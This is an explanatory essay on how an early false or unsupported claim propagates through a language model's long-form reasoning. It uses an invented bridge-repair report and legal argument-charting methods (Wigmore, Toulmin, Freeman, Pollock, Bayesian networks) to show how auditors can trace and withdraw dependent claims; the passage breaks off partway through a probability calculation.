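# How an early false claim spreads through a model's long-form reasoning, and how to trace it

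## How later claims come to rest on earlier ones

When a language model writes a long answer, a worked mathematical solution or a research report, most of its statements depend on earlier ones. A recommendation at the end may rest on a diagnosis in the middle, which rests on a date or measurement near the start. If the date is wrong, the recommendation may be wrong too, even though every sentence follows sensibly from the one before it. Researchers call false or invented statements in a model's output hallucinations. They use the term error propagation when an error in one statement spreads to later ones, and snowballing when a model tends to make further false claims because an earlier one is already in its text.

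The way models write makes this spread possible. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the user's request and all the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

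$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A model generates each token from all the text before it, and nothing in that text marks which sentences the model copied from a document and which it made up. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compares the moment of error to a lottery. Several continuations are possible before the draw, and afterward one of them is fixed in the text for every later step. In Chakrabarti's measurements on the Qwen3 family of models, uncertainty over the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim but had halved within a single token, so the hesitation left little trace.

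A model does not always build on a false sentence in its input. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, the first experiment on snowballing, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) saw GPT-4 admit an early mistake and revise its answer in a limited number of cases. More often, the model built on the mistake, which they attribute to training that teaches models to continue a text consistently, whatever it contains.

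Newer designs have not changed this. Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the answer can rest on that earlier text. "Looped transformers" pass each token through the same layers several times, but this looping happens within the computation for one token, and the model still writes one token after another. According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design. Raschka, a writer on machine learning who reviewed those reports in September 2026, thought they were very likely right but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed them.

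### An invented report on a bridge

In this invented example, a town council asks a model whether to replace the deck of a bridge (the slab that carries the road), and the model replies with a report containing ten statements.

| | Statement | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The bridge opened in 1962. | A source |
| C2 | The town last replaced the deck in 1988. | None |
| C3 | Decks of this kind last about 30 years. | A source |
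| C4 | The deck is past its service life. | C2 and C3 |
| C5 | A 2024 inspection found cracks in the deck. | A source |
| C6 | The cracks come from age. | C4 and C5 |
| C7 | Repair is not worthwhile. | C6 |
| C8 | 14,000 vehicles cross the bridge daily. | A source |
| C9 | An unplanned closure would be costly. | C8 |
| C10 | The town should replace the deck next year. | C7 and C9 |

C2 is false. The town replaced the deck in 2011, so by the rule in C3 it should last until about 2041.

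Each line of the table is a *claim*, a single statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own. The boundaries between claims are partly subjective. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, define a claim as an atomic proposition, but they choose not to formalize the boundaries and use a language model to split the text into claims.

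A *premise* is a claim that another claim relies on, as C4 relies on C2 and C3. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition for mathematics. There, a step's premises are a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed.

A claim is *unsupported* if neither a source nor earlier sound claims give adequate grounds for it. It may still be true. If the model had guessed 2011 without a source, C2 would have been true but unsupported.

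C2 is an *original error*, a false or unsupported claim whose fault originates in the claim itself. C4 is an *inherited error*, a claim that follows from its premises, one of which is faulty. Mukherjee and colleagues call these native errors and accumulation errors. They say earlier work on checking mathematical solutions handled inherited errors only by discarding every step after the first mistake. In the bridge report, that rule would discard C3, C5, C8 and C9, which are all sound.

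To do better, an overseer needs a *dependency graph*, which has a point for each claim and an arrow from each premise to the claim that relies on it. The graph of the bridge report has ten points and eight arrows. A claim's *dependents* are all the claims that can be reached from it by following the arrows. The arrows lead from C2 to C4, then to C6, C7 and C10, so C2 has four dependents. Correcting C2 does not affect the other five claims (C1, C3, C5, C8 and C9). C10 also rests on C9, which is sound, but C9 concerns the cost of an unplanned closure, and that cost alone does not justify tearing out a deck from 2011.

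Withdrawing a claim is a milder step than calling it false. Once the council knows the true date, it can call C4 false, but C6, C7 and C10 have only lost their support. The cracks might still come from poor concrete, and replacement might still be right. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give a mathematical example of this, in which a model derives a true statement from a false one.

Sometimes a claim that depends on a false one does not need to be withdrawn. Suppose the report had given a second reason for C7, such as a builder's quotation showing that repair would cost more than a new deck. C7 would then have adequate grounds without C2. Simple arrows handle this badly because, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues note, they offer no unique way to draw a claim that follows from either of two others. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system for automating research that uses a ledger to distinguish evidence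 that supports a claim on its own from evidence that supports it only in combination. When one record is rejected, the rejection propagates to the claims linked to it.

People can disagree about the arrows. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) explains dependence with the classic proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, in which the step "$p^2$ is even" is valid only if the reader keeps the preceding step, "$p^2=2q^2$". Few people would dispute that arrow, but an engineer might well dispute the one from C4 to C6 if the inspector's photographs alone showed that the cracks came from age. Even for mathematics, Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is immediate for a professional may not be for a schoolchild.

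### Reliance, common cause and mere order

C5 comes after C2 but does not depend on it. This is easy to see in a short report, but in statistics over many texts it is easy to assume that a later claim relies on an earlier one. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three systems write short biographies and paid people to check them against Wikipedia. For all three, facts later in the biography were less accurate. They offered two explanations. Early errors may spread to later text, or the facts that biographies open with, such as nationality and profession, may appear more often in training data. The position of the errors alone does not show which explanation is right.

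There is some reason to doubt that much of the decline is inherited error as defined above. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues had a model draw dependency graphs for biographies from the same dataset, the graphs were nonsensical, with arrows running in circles. They attribute this to the material, because a biography has no inherent direction of argument. For example, a person's birthplace is not a premise for a prize won at forty. An early error in such a text may still make a model more likely to make further errors, but there are few logical dependencies through which it could spread.

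Two claims can also be false for the same reason. For example, the model might have confused the bridge with another one upstream, and also written that the town renewed the railings in 1988. Neither date would rest on the other, so finding one wrong would be a good reason to check the other, but not to withdraw it.

Chakrabarti tried to separate this kind of common cause from real influence. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. An obscure topic would produce such clusters without any influence, so Chakrabarti repeated the count using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the clustering remained. This control probably does not account for some parts of an answer being harder than others, as when two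 dates come from the same badly documented decade.

Even proof that an earlier claim influenced a later one would not make it a premise of the later one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 says that 9677 is not a prime number and then justifies this with the false product 13 × 745 = 9677. The model apparently wrote the product to fit the answer, but in the argument the product is the premise and the answer is the conclusion. Any report that opens with a summary also puts its conclusion before its premises. If the bridge report had begun with C10, its first faulty sentence would have depended on the original error some paragraphs below. To find out whether one claim relies on another, a reader has to ask what grounds it would have left without the other, whichever comes first.

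### What separate verdicts leave out

Most automatic checking of long texts ignores these relations. The usual pipeline, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, decomposes a text into atomic claims, retrieves evidence for each and verifies them one at a time. FActScore is the best-known example. Its score for a text $y$ is the share of atomic facts that a chosen source of knowledge supports, with every fact in the list $A_y$ counting equally:

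$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of facts in }A_y\text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

AI companies publish figures of this type. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one, as identified by a grading model with web access. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats an error that a user had flagged. Such counts are useful for comparing models but much less useful to someone examining a single faulty report.

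A checker who applied FActScore's rule to the bridge report, with the town's records as the source, would find no support for C2, C4, C6, C7 or C10 and score the report at 50 percent. A grader who counted only demonstrable errors would mark C2 and C4, or 20 percent of the claims, as wrong. Someone who read each claim in light of the text before it would fault only C2, because the rest follows, and would accept the recommendation. The council could not learn from any of these results that C2 came first and that four other claims must be withdrawn with it. A report with five unrelated mistakes would also score 50 percent under FActScore's rule, but it would need five separate corrections, while the bridge report needs one new date and a review of four claims.

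Min and colleagues found dependents in their data. One biography said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain program, a claim the checkers marked as unsupported. They labeled the next fact, that the program is a TV show, "Irrelevant" because it only elaborated on the unsupported one. Passages about the wrong person got the same label. About 14 percent of the labels for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, were "Irrelevant", and most of those facts were dependents. They stay in the denominator of the score, so each lowers it as much as an original error does.

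Splitting a response into separate claims causes part of the trouble, because a claim that has lost its context can fail unfairly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) defines atomic claims as statements that a checker can verify independently of the rest of the response, and its procedure has to restore pronoun references, causes and times that the split would otherwise remove. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about a politician's view of regulation in one field. If the extracted claim omits the field, a checker may call it false because of his views on AI or healthcare. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature under which splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects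 more broadly that a flat list of yes-or-no checks cannot express order or grouping.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how much checking claims separately can miss. They used a model to split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and retell them in a false order. Every event stayed true, but the implied causes changed. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, which had happened earlier. FActScore, which checks claims separately, distinguished the honest versions from the misleading ones with an AUC-ROC of 50.45, where 50 is chance. The same underlying model reached 64.23 when it read the whole text at once, the best result of any existing method in the test. This is indirect evidence about inherited error, because the order of events differs from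 the structure of premises, but a flat list of claims loses both.

Checking each claim separately and deleting those that fail can remove claims that later steps depend on. In a geometry solution shown by Rubin-Toles and colleagues, such a filter removed one of two expressions for the slope of a line but kept the next step, which begins "Setting these equal". They call the standard behind this filter *independent factuality*. Their alternative, *coherent factuality*, requires each claim to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge.

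Another practical reason to look for the original error is that it may be the easiest to check. C2 can be checked against a single maintenance record, but no record settles C7. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied pipelines in which several models pass work along in sequence, and found that GPT-4o's detection of errors fell by 21.1 percentage points over four stages, as raw figures turned into conclusions in prose. A check at the first handover caught 75.4 percent of the errors while they were still bare numbers. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that FActScore judges only a single model's output and does not follow an unsupported claim into the next model's input. A few newer tests do reward finding the original error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for instance, scores programs that check the record of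 a research run by whether they identify the earliest error.

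## Evidence charts and argument diagrams

Lawyers faced the problem in the bridge report long before language models existed. A verdict can rest on hundreds of statements, many of which matter only because of other statements, and a mistake in one can affect the verdict. In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, dean of the law school at Northwestern University, published a method for diagramming such evidence in an article, "The Problem of Proof". He also set it out in a long textbook, *The Principles of Judicial Proof*, which he later retitled *The Science of Judicial Proof*. From 1950 on, philosophers developed simpler diagrams for arguments of any kind.

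An *evidence chart*, in Wigmore's tradition, links items of evidence to the fact someone wants to prove. An *argument diagram* shows which reasons support or attack which conclusions. Both contain a dependency graph and add marks for things that plain arrows don't show, such as whether a claim has a source and whether anyone has answered an objection to it. An *auditor*, a person or program that checks a finished text, could use those marks to look for a claim like C2.

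### Wigmore's method

Wigmore thought lawyers spent too much effort on which evidence a court may hear and too little on what that evidence proves. In *The Logic of Forensic Proof*, a guide for courts and expert witnesses, Roberts and Aitken quote his complaint that logicians had rules for single inferences but no system for a mass of contested evidence. Since nobody can keep all that evidence in mind at once, he proposed "a conscious juxtaposition of detailed ideas" on paper.

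The person who draws the chart begins with a *key list*, which gives every statement a number. The chart contains only numbers, shapes and lines. The ultimate *probandum*, Wigmore's word for the matter that someone has to prove, goes at the top. In a criminal case, the law fixes the level below it. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum, 2013) explains that for first-degree murder, the prosecution must show that the victim was killed, that the defendant did it, that the defendant intended it and that the intention came beforehand. Schum knows of no other field with this advantage. No statute lists what a council must establish before it replaces a bridge deck, so anyone who charts the bridge report has to choose this level without such help.

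Goodwin (2000) sets out the symbols in *Wigmore's Chart Method*. A square stands for testimony, meaning the fact that a witness asserted something. A circle stands for any other fact, including circumstantial evidence. An upward arrow runs from a premise to the conclusion it supports, and a small circle on the arrow means that the premise refutes the conclusion instead. Triangles stand for what Wigmore called explanations, which accept a piece of evidence but take away its force. They go to the left of the claim they threaten, and replies to them go to the right. An explanation differs from a denial. In Roberts and Aitken's examples, a defendant who says he was not there denies the charge, while one who says he stabbed in self-defense explains it.

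Further marks record what the charter believes. A dot inside a shape means belief and two dots strong belief, a small open circle means disbelief, and a question mark means doubt. The charter can also double an arrowhead to show a strong inference or put a question mark beside a weak one. Wigmore did not think that logic could supply these judgments. In a passage Goodwin quotes, he writes that the chart "need not show us what our belief ought to be". (Later authors replaced the marks with probabilities, which raise problems of their own.)

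One of Wigmore's examples is a 1901 murder case, *Commonwealth v. Umilian*. Item 8 on his key list is that Umilian felt a murderous desire for revenge on Jedrusik. Wigmore placed the reason below it. Jedrusik had tried to stop Umilian's marriage by writing to the priest under an invented name and falsely accusing Umilian of bigamy. Wigmore placed an explanation to the left, that the marriage went ahead, so the anger would have faded. He placed two replies to the right. The men still met every day, and Umilian's wife remained in the same place, so jealousy probably continued. Squares at the bottom stand for the witnesses to each of these facts.

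Wigmore wanted the person making a chart to draw every step of inference, including those people take without noticing, because any step can be doubted. This could go on forever, but Goodwin, who has taught the method, offers a practical limit. A step needs to be on the chart if the person making it can name a doubt that the step has to overcome.

It is less clear whether the chart should also include the general rule behind a step. Schum reports that Wigmore suggested recording such rules, but Goodwin quotes him arguing against it. On this view, a lawyer who argues that a witness is biased because he is related to a party gains nothing by adding that relatives are biased witnesses, since the court must then judge the rule instead of the step. Wigmore made an exception for rules supported by their own evidence, such as an expert's testimony. C3 in the bridge report, the rule that decks last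 about 30 years, would qualify because it has a source.

### Neglect and revival

The method had almost no influence in Wigmore's lifetime. William Twining, the British legal scholar who later did most to revive it, wrote that it was very poorly received. This was partly because of the symbols. Roberts and Aitken, who sympathize with Wigmore, admit that a newcomer may take his notation for "some kind of semi-demonic parlour game". A full chart also took a long time to make, and most scholars of evidence continued to write about admissibility.

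In the late 1960s Schum, who worked on probabilistic reasoning and had no legal training, came across the book in a library basement. Twining and Terence Anderson, a former trial lawyer, began to teach the method in London and Miami and published a textbook in 1991. Schum joined them for the second edition. *The trial lawyer's standpoint* (Anderson, Schum and Twining, 2009) presents charting as part of ordinary trial preparation. Charting has since spread to at least a dozen teachers of evidence law in several countries, by Twining's count, but to few practicing lawyers.

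Those who revived Wigmore's charts use fewer symbols. They also ask whoever draws a chart to begin by stating a standpoint, which covers who they are, their purpose and the stage of the case. Roberts and Aitken would go further and drop all 22 of Wigmore's symbols for the strength of evidence. In their view, a chart maps the inferences in an argument, and people decide by other means how far to trust a witness. Goodwin would also drop most of the symbols, but would keep the squares for evidence and the triangles for objections and replies. Those squares and triangles are also the most helpful symbols for charting a model's report.

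The largest test of the revived method concerned Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for a murder they may not have committed. Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane charted 395 items of evidence, 226 from the trial and 169 from later years. Only 164 bore directly on what the prosecution had to prove. Schum calls the other 231 ancillary evidence. They bear on the strength of a link between other items, such as whether a witness could have seen what he described. The bridge report's ten claims include no ancillary evidence, such as how the town counted the traffic or how closely the inspector looked.

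### The bridge report as a chart

An auditor charting the bridge report can use the ten numbered claims as the key list and give each source its own number, as Wigmore did with witnesses. C1, C3, C5 and C8 have sources, which become items 1.1, 3.1, 5.1 and 8.1. The auditor then looks for other explanations of the evidence. One is that poor concrete caused the cracks, and this becomes item 11. In the figure below, round brackets stand for Wigmore's circles, square brackets for his squares and slashes for his triangles. Each item supports the one it hangs from, except item 11, which is an objection and stands beside the item it challenges.

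```
(10) The town should replace the deck next year
 |-- (7) Repair is not worthwhile
 |    `-- (6) The cracks come from age   /11\ Poor concrete caused them
 |         |-- (4) The deck is past its service life
 |         |    |-- (2) The town last replaced the deck in 1988
 |         |    |    `-- nothing
 |         |    `-- (3) Decks of this kind last about 30 years
 |         |         `-- [3.1] Source
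 |         `-- (5) A 2024 inspection found cracks in the deck
 |              `-- [5.1] Source
 `-- (9) An unplanned closure would be costly
      `-- (8) 14,000 vehicles cross the bridge daily
           `-- [8.1] Source

(1) The bridge opened in 1962
 `-- [1.1] Source
```

Goodwin describes two checks that someone drawing a chart can make by eye. One is whether every line of argument ends at the bottom in a square, or in something that the jury can see or that the court accepts as common knowledge. In the bridge report, every line does except the one that ends in C2. The auditor can find this gap without knowing anything about bridges or knowing that C2 is false. The same gap would appear if C2 had given the correct year, 2011, as a guess.

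An auditor can also check whether each triangle on the left has an answer on the right. Item 11 has none, because the report mentions no cause of the cracks except age. The chart also shows that C1, the opening date, supports nothing, so an auditor with little time can skip it.

The first check is less reliable for a model's report than for a trial. When a witness testifies in court, everyone present knows that the witness said it, even if they doubt that it is true. But a model writes its own citations, and a cited source may not exist or may concern another bridge. The auditor has to open each source before drawing a square for it, or a false citation will be treated as established evidence.

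### Toulmin's parts and the missing warrant

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought deductive logic had little to offer for everyday reasoning. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he divided an argument into six parts according to what each part does. *The Evolution of Argumentation Mining* (Lytos, Lagkas and colleagues, 2019), a survey of programs that extract arguments from text, reproduces his best-known example. The *data* are that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the *claim* is that Harry is a British subject. The *warrant* is the general rule that justifies the step from data to claim, here that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The *backing* supports the warrant, in this case with certain statutes. The *qualifier*, "presumably", expresses how firmly the claim follows, and the *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which it would not follow, such as both of Harry's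 parents being aliens.

The step from C2 and C3 to C4 fits this pattern well:

| Part | In the bridge report |
|---|---|
| Data | C2: the town last replaced the deck in 1988 |
| Warrant | C3: decks of this kind last about 30 years |
| Backing | The source for C3 |
| Qualifier | "Presumably", which the report leaves out |
| Rebuttal | Unless something has lengthened the deck's life, such as a waterproof layer |
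| Claim | C4: the deck is past its service life |

The report makes a small mistake by leaving a qualifier out of C4. The typical life in C3 is "about" 30 years, but C4 presents it as certain that the deck has passed it. An auditor who only followed the arrows would probably not notice.

However, the table makes the worst fault harder to see. It lists C2 as data, which Lytos and colleagues describe as indisputable. Toulmin recognized that someone might challenge the data and that the arguer would then have to defend them with a further argument. But unlike Wigmore's bottom row of squares, Toulmin's layout doesn't prompt anyone to make that challenge.

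At C6, Toulmin's layout is more useful than arrows alone. The data are C4, that the deck is past its service life, and C5, that it has cracks. An auditor who fills in Toulmin's parts will find no warrant in the report and will have to supply one, such as "when a deck past its service life has cracks, age caused them". Once written out, this rule looks doubtful, because old decks can also crack from overloading or road salt. It has no backing either. The arrows would show that C6 relies on C4 and C5, but not that the report needs this rule to get from them to C6.

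Wigmore's triangles help an auditor find the same weak point in a different way, which Goodwin argues is often better. In her example, from the Roman teacher Quintilian, a man's bloody cloak is taken as evidence that he was involved in a stabbing. The warrant would be that people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings, which sounds false, yet the blood is still some evidence against him. It is more useful to ask whether the blood could have come from a sacrificed chicken or a nosebleed, and then to look for evidence against each. In the bridge example, an engineer could test the concrete, but the general rule about old decks and cracks would be hard to test. But Wigmore's method depends on the auditor thinking of other causes. Writing out the warrant takes less knowledge of bridges, so it may suit an auditor from outside the field.

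### Linked and convergent support

Most argument diagrams today descend from Monroe Beardsley's *Practical Logic* (1950). Beardsley, an American philosopher who apparently did not know Wigmore's charts, numbered the statements in a text, circled the numbers and joined them with arrows. He described three kinds of support. In *serial* support, one claim supports a second, which supports a third, as C6 supports C7 and C7 supports C10. In *convergent* support, separate reasons each support the same conclusion. In *divergent* support, one reason supports several conclusions. The bridge report has no divergent support, but if it had also used C2 to argue that the builder's guarantee had run out, C2 would have supported two claims, and its falsity would have spread to both.

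In a 1973 textbook, Stephen Thomas added the term *linked* for premises that support a conclusion only together. C2 and C3 are linked because neither the date of the last replacement nor the usual life of a deck gives a reason, without the other, to think this deck is worn out. James Freeman combined this tradition with Toulmin's in 1991. He treated the qualifier as a mark of how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and drew objections to the side of the main argument. In his diagrams a warrant may appear as another linked premise, as C3 does in the chart above. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (Hahn, Madsen and Reed, 2022) reports that most computational models of argument rest on Freeman's account.

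Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, studied the kinds of reasoning step that the arrows represent. He collected common patterns of everyday argument, such as relying on an expert or on a sign, and gave each a set of critical questions. One of his questions about signs is whether something else would explain the observation better. The report treats the cracks as a sign of age, so this question gives an auditor a reason to consider poor concrete, even without special knowledge of decks.

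The difference between linked and convergent support determines what an auditor must withdraw. Suppose that the premises of a claim $c$ fall into groups, with linked premises in the same group and convergent reasons in different ones. Then:

$$c \text{ keeps its support} \iff \text{in at least one group, every premise keeps its support}$$

A source that the auditor has checked counts as its own group. In the original bridge report, every claim has only one group. When C2 fails, the group {C2, C3} fails too, even though C3 is sound, so C4 loses its support. The groups {C4, C5}, {C6} and {C7, C9} then fail in turn, so C6, C7 and C10 lose their support as well. The builder's quotation imagined earlier would have given C7 a second group. C4 and C6 would still have lost their support, but C7 and C10 would have kept theirs.

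Wigmore's original notation does not handle this case well because, according to Goodwin, Wigmore drew all arguments with several premises as linked. An auditor who followed him exactly would withdraw C7 despite the quotation. For tracing errors, it is therefore better to combine Wigmore's squares and triangles with the arrows from Thomas and Freeman.

### Attacks on a claim and attacks on a step

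The philosopher John Pollock, who was among the first to connect philosophical work on fallible reasoning with artificial intelligence, described two ways in which new information can defeat an argument. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to think the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. His standard example is an object that looks red. If a trustworthy person reports that it is really white, this rebuts the conclusion that it is red. Learning instead that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts the step from "it looks red" to "it is red", but the object may still be red.

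C6 can also be either rebutted or undercut. If an engineer showed that poor concrete had caused the cracks, that would rebut C6, and the council could call it false. Showing that new decks of this kind often develop the same cracks would only undercut the step to C6, because age might still be the cause. The council could then say only that the report gives no good reason to believe C6.

Neither word describes what happens when C2 turns out to have no source. That removes a premise, and later work on formal argument calls it an undermining attack. The town's record of the 2011 replacement does more, because it rebuts C2 and, together with C3, also rebuts C4.

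An auditor who only checks whether premises are true can miss undercutting. If the town really had last replaced the deck in 1988, every premise of C6 would have been true, but the inference from them would still have relied on an unstated and doubtful rule. C6 would then have been an original error, even though no false claim came before it. In the actual report, C6 may have both a false premise and a doubtful inference, so correcting the date would not be enough to clear it.

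### Three drawings of the Kercher evidence

There are other ways to draw a case besides Wigmore's. *A comparison of graphical methods* (Dawid, Dotto and colleagues, 2024) diagrams part of the evidence on the murder of Meredith Kercher, a British student killed in Perugia, Italy, in 2007, in three ways. A court convicted her flatmate Amanda Knox and Knox's boyfriend Raffaele Sollecito in 2009, and Italy's supreme court finally cleared both in 2015. The researchers extracted 49 numbered statements from the judgment of the first trial. They focused on a kitchen knife from Sollecito's apartment, which the prosecution believed was the murder weapon, and left out the disputed DNA evidence.

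The Wigmore chart's probandum was that the knife was consistent with Kercher's wounds, as many other knives would have been. The stronger, more obvious probandum, that this knife killed her, could not be used because none of the statements bore on it directly. Twenty of the 49 statements had no bearing even on the weaker one. The chart also exposed a gap in an argument based on a defense expert's testimony that a knife entered the larger wound at least two or three times. That testimony alone does not indicate whose knife it was. Connecting it to the probandum required adding a step that the judgment did not contain, that the fatal knife was smaller than Sollecito's.

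However, most of the testimony consisted of bare conclusions, so the chart had little reasoning to display. It also did not show how plausible each step was or the order of events.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity with a table of probabilities that depend on the points with arrows into it. For example, the second team suggested a probability of 0.9 that one expert would find the wounds compatible with a single knife if only one knife had been used, and 0.2 if more had been used. Once every table is complete, software can calculate the probability that Sollecito's knife was the weapon. The team filled in only a few tables because they thought the numbers were hard to defend, so the network did not produce that probability.

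In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow is also an assumption. The team drew no arrows between the experts who testified about the number of knives, and so assumed that, given the facts about the knives, no expert's testimony depended on another's. Dawid and colleagues point out that this would be wrong if the experts had conferred. Readers can easily overlook an assumption made by leaving out an arrow. The main diagram also hid much of the testimony inside boxes that readers had to open.

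The arrows in such a network usually run from a possible event to the evidence it would produce, whereas Wigmore's run from evidence to conclusion. An auditor who followed the network's arrows to find what depends on a claim would often go the wrong way. But a Bayesian network can show a common cause, which a Wigmore chart does badly. In the example imagined earlier, a single point representing the mix-up between two bridges could have arrows to every wrong date. Goodwin found the same weakness in Wigmore charts when students tried to chart the theory that someone had framed the defendant. They had to repeat the whole plot beside each piece of evidence, or mention it repeatedly without explanation.

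The third drawing was a *chain event graph*, in which each path from left to right is one possible story. The graph began with four possibilities: Sollecito's knife made both wounds, only the larger, only the smaller, or neither. Each path then continued through later events, such as whether someone washed the knife. The graph showed the order of events, and a path could end where there was nothing more to explain. But it was large and hard to read, and Dawid and colleagues estimated that software for such graphs was about 30 years behind software for Bayesian networks.

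One set of statements in the case closely resembles the problem in this report. A police inspector falsely told Knox that there was blood on the knife, though tests of the blade had found starch. Knox told her mother that this worried her, and the court treated her worry as evidence that the knife might have been the weapon. The false statement had led to a true one about her state of mind, and then to a bad inference. The Wigmore team classed all of these items as having no bearing on the wounds. That was reasonable for their probandum, but it hid how the error had reached the court's reasoning. To trace an error, an auditor has to chart the argument as its author made it, including the unsound steps.

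Different people drew the three diagrams, which limits the comparison as a test of methods. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the drawings make slightly different arguments and that someone else would probably have drawn each of them differently. Some of the apparent differences between the methods may come from the teams instead.

### Objections to charting

The oldest objection to evidence charts is that they take so much work. Goodwin mentions a student's chart that was 37 feet long and another with 613 numbered propositions. She notes that Wigmore wanted all the evidence on the chart and offered no principle for leaving anything out.

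Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022), in *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, tested whether working judges could use a simpler version. They taught it to 15 French magistrates, using the complete files of two real cases. The list of items could exceed 100 even in simple cases, and they concluded that the method was impractical for routine use in French courts.

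They did see benefits. Without charts, judges tended to list points for and against the defendant without connecting them. In one case, a hotel maid accused of stealing a watch explained that she had gone back into the guest's room only to close a window. According to a summary of the corridor video, she was inside for two minutes, far longer than the 25 seconds investigators thought the task would take. A detailed log of the same video suggested she was inside for only 18 seconds. Charting the two documents together showed that the summary, which was the basis for the suspicion, was the weaker one. The study had no comparison group, though, so it cannot show that judges would have missed this without a chart.

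The work of drawing a chart is a weaker objection when the purpose is to trace one error. An auditor who already suspects C2 can start there and draw only the path up to C10, along with the other premises at each step. The objection is stronger when nobody knows where to look, because the auditor then has to search the whole report for unsupported claims. Programs that draw the chart could reduce the work, if they draw it correctly.

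A second objection is that a chart presents the opinions of the person who drew it as if they were the structure of the case. In the other French case, a stabbing, Leclerc and colleagues prepared a chart with six main facts against the defendant and three in his favor, two of them marked as doubtful. An appeal court had acquitted him, and a third of the magistrates also thought the evidence insufficient. Some accused the researchers of choosing facts that favored the prosecution. They also objected to the wording "the defendant may have been present", because they thought that either the evidence proved he was there or he should get the benefit of the doubt.

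The magistrates also noticed that the police had never found the knife and had not followed up a neighbor's report of a person who left in a green car. Neither point appeared on the chart, because the method started from the evidence in the file. A chart of a model's report has the same limit. An auditor can use it to see that C2 has no source, since C2 is in the report, but not to discover a cheaper way to mend the deck that the model never looked for.

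Wigmore answered such doubts by calling the method provisional and inviting anyone who disliked it to devise another or see how well they could do without one. Roberts and Aitken add that a chart only has to improve on unaided intuition. This answers the complaint that charts are not objective, but charts can still look more objective than they are. A stated standpoint helps with that problem. Making the chart explicit can also help, as it let the French magistrates say exactly which facts and wordings they thought biased.

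The third objection is that two careful people will draw different charts of the same text. Hahn and colleagues accept this. They doubt that even a moderately complex argument has a single true structure, and would judge a chart by whether it serves its purpose. When they charted a debate about how best to communicate probabilities, each first analyzed the central paper alone, and then they met to settle their differences. To leave less room for interpretation, they quoted the paper instead of paraphrasing it and used general links such as "supports" instead of finer categories. They began with little detail and proposed to add more where someone disputed a point. They did not report how closely their separate analyses had agreed. Lytos and colleagues note that when people applied a version of Toulmin's model to web texts, their agreement was low on some topics, which suggests that more elaborate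 schemes give people more to disagree about.

Such differences hardly matter for some purposes, but in tracing an error, a single arrow can change which claims must be withdrawn. If an auditor draws the disputable arrow from C4 to C6, for example, the recommendation must be withdrawn along with the false date. If the auditor leaves it out and relies on the inspector's photographs instead, only C4 depends on the date, and the recommendation keeps its support. Even if auditors agreed on every other arrow, the council would still have to ask an engineer what the photographs show.

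## How doubt should pass along a chain of claims

An auditor can use the rule for linked and convergent premises to decide what to withdraw once C2 has failed. But until someone checks the town's maintenance record, C2 is only doubtful. The auditor has to use some probability to work out how much of that doubt reaches the recommendation, and whether to check C2 before the other nine claims.

### Support along one route

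Suppose the auditor gives C2 a probability of 0.6, because the report cites no source for it. Suppose also that each later step toward C10 holds with probability 0.9 when its premises are true, and that the other premises on the way (C3, C5 and C9) are certain. The support that reaches each claim through C2 is then a product:

| Claim | Calculation | Support through C2 |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
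| C4 | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| C6 | 0.6 × 0.9² | 0.49 |
| C7 | 0.6 × 0.9³ | 0.44 |
| C10 | 0.6 × 0.9⁴ | 0.39 |

Dawid and colleagues use the same rule in their chain event graphs, where the probability of a story is the product of the probabilities along its path. The rule is exact if each 0.9 is the chance that a step holds when every earlier step is true. Using 0.9 for every step is a simplification, and experiments that plant early errors have measured rates that vary.

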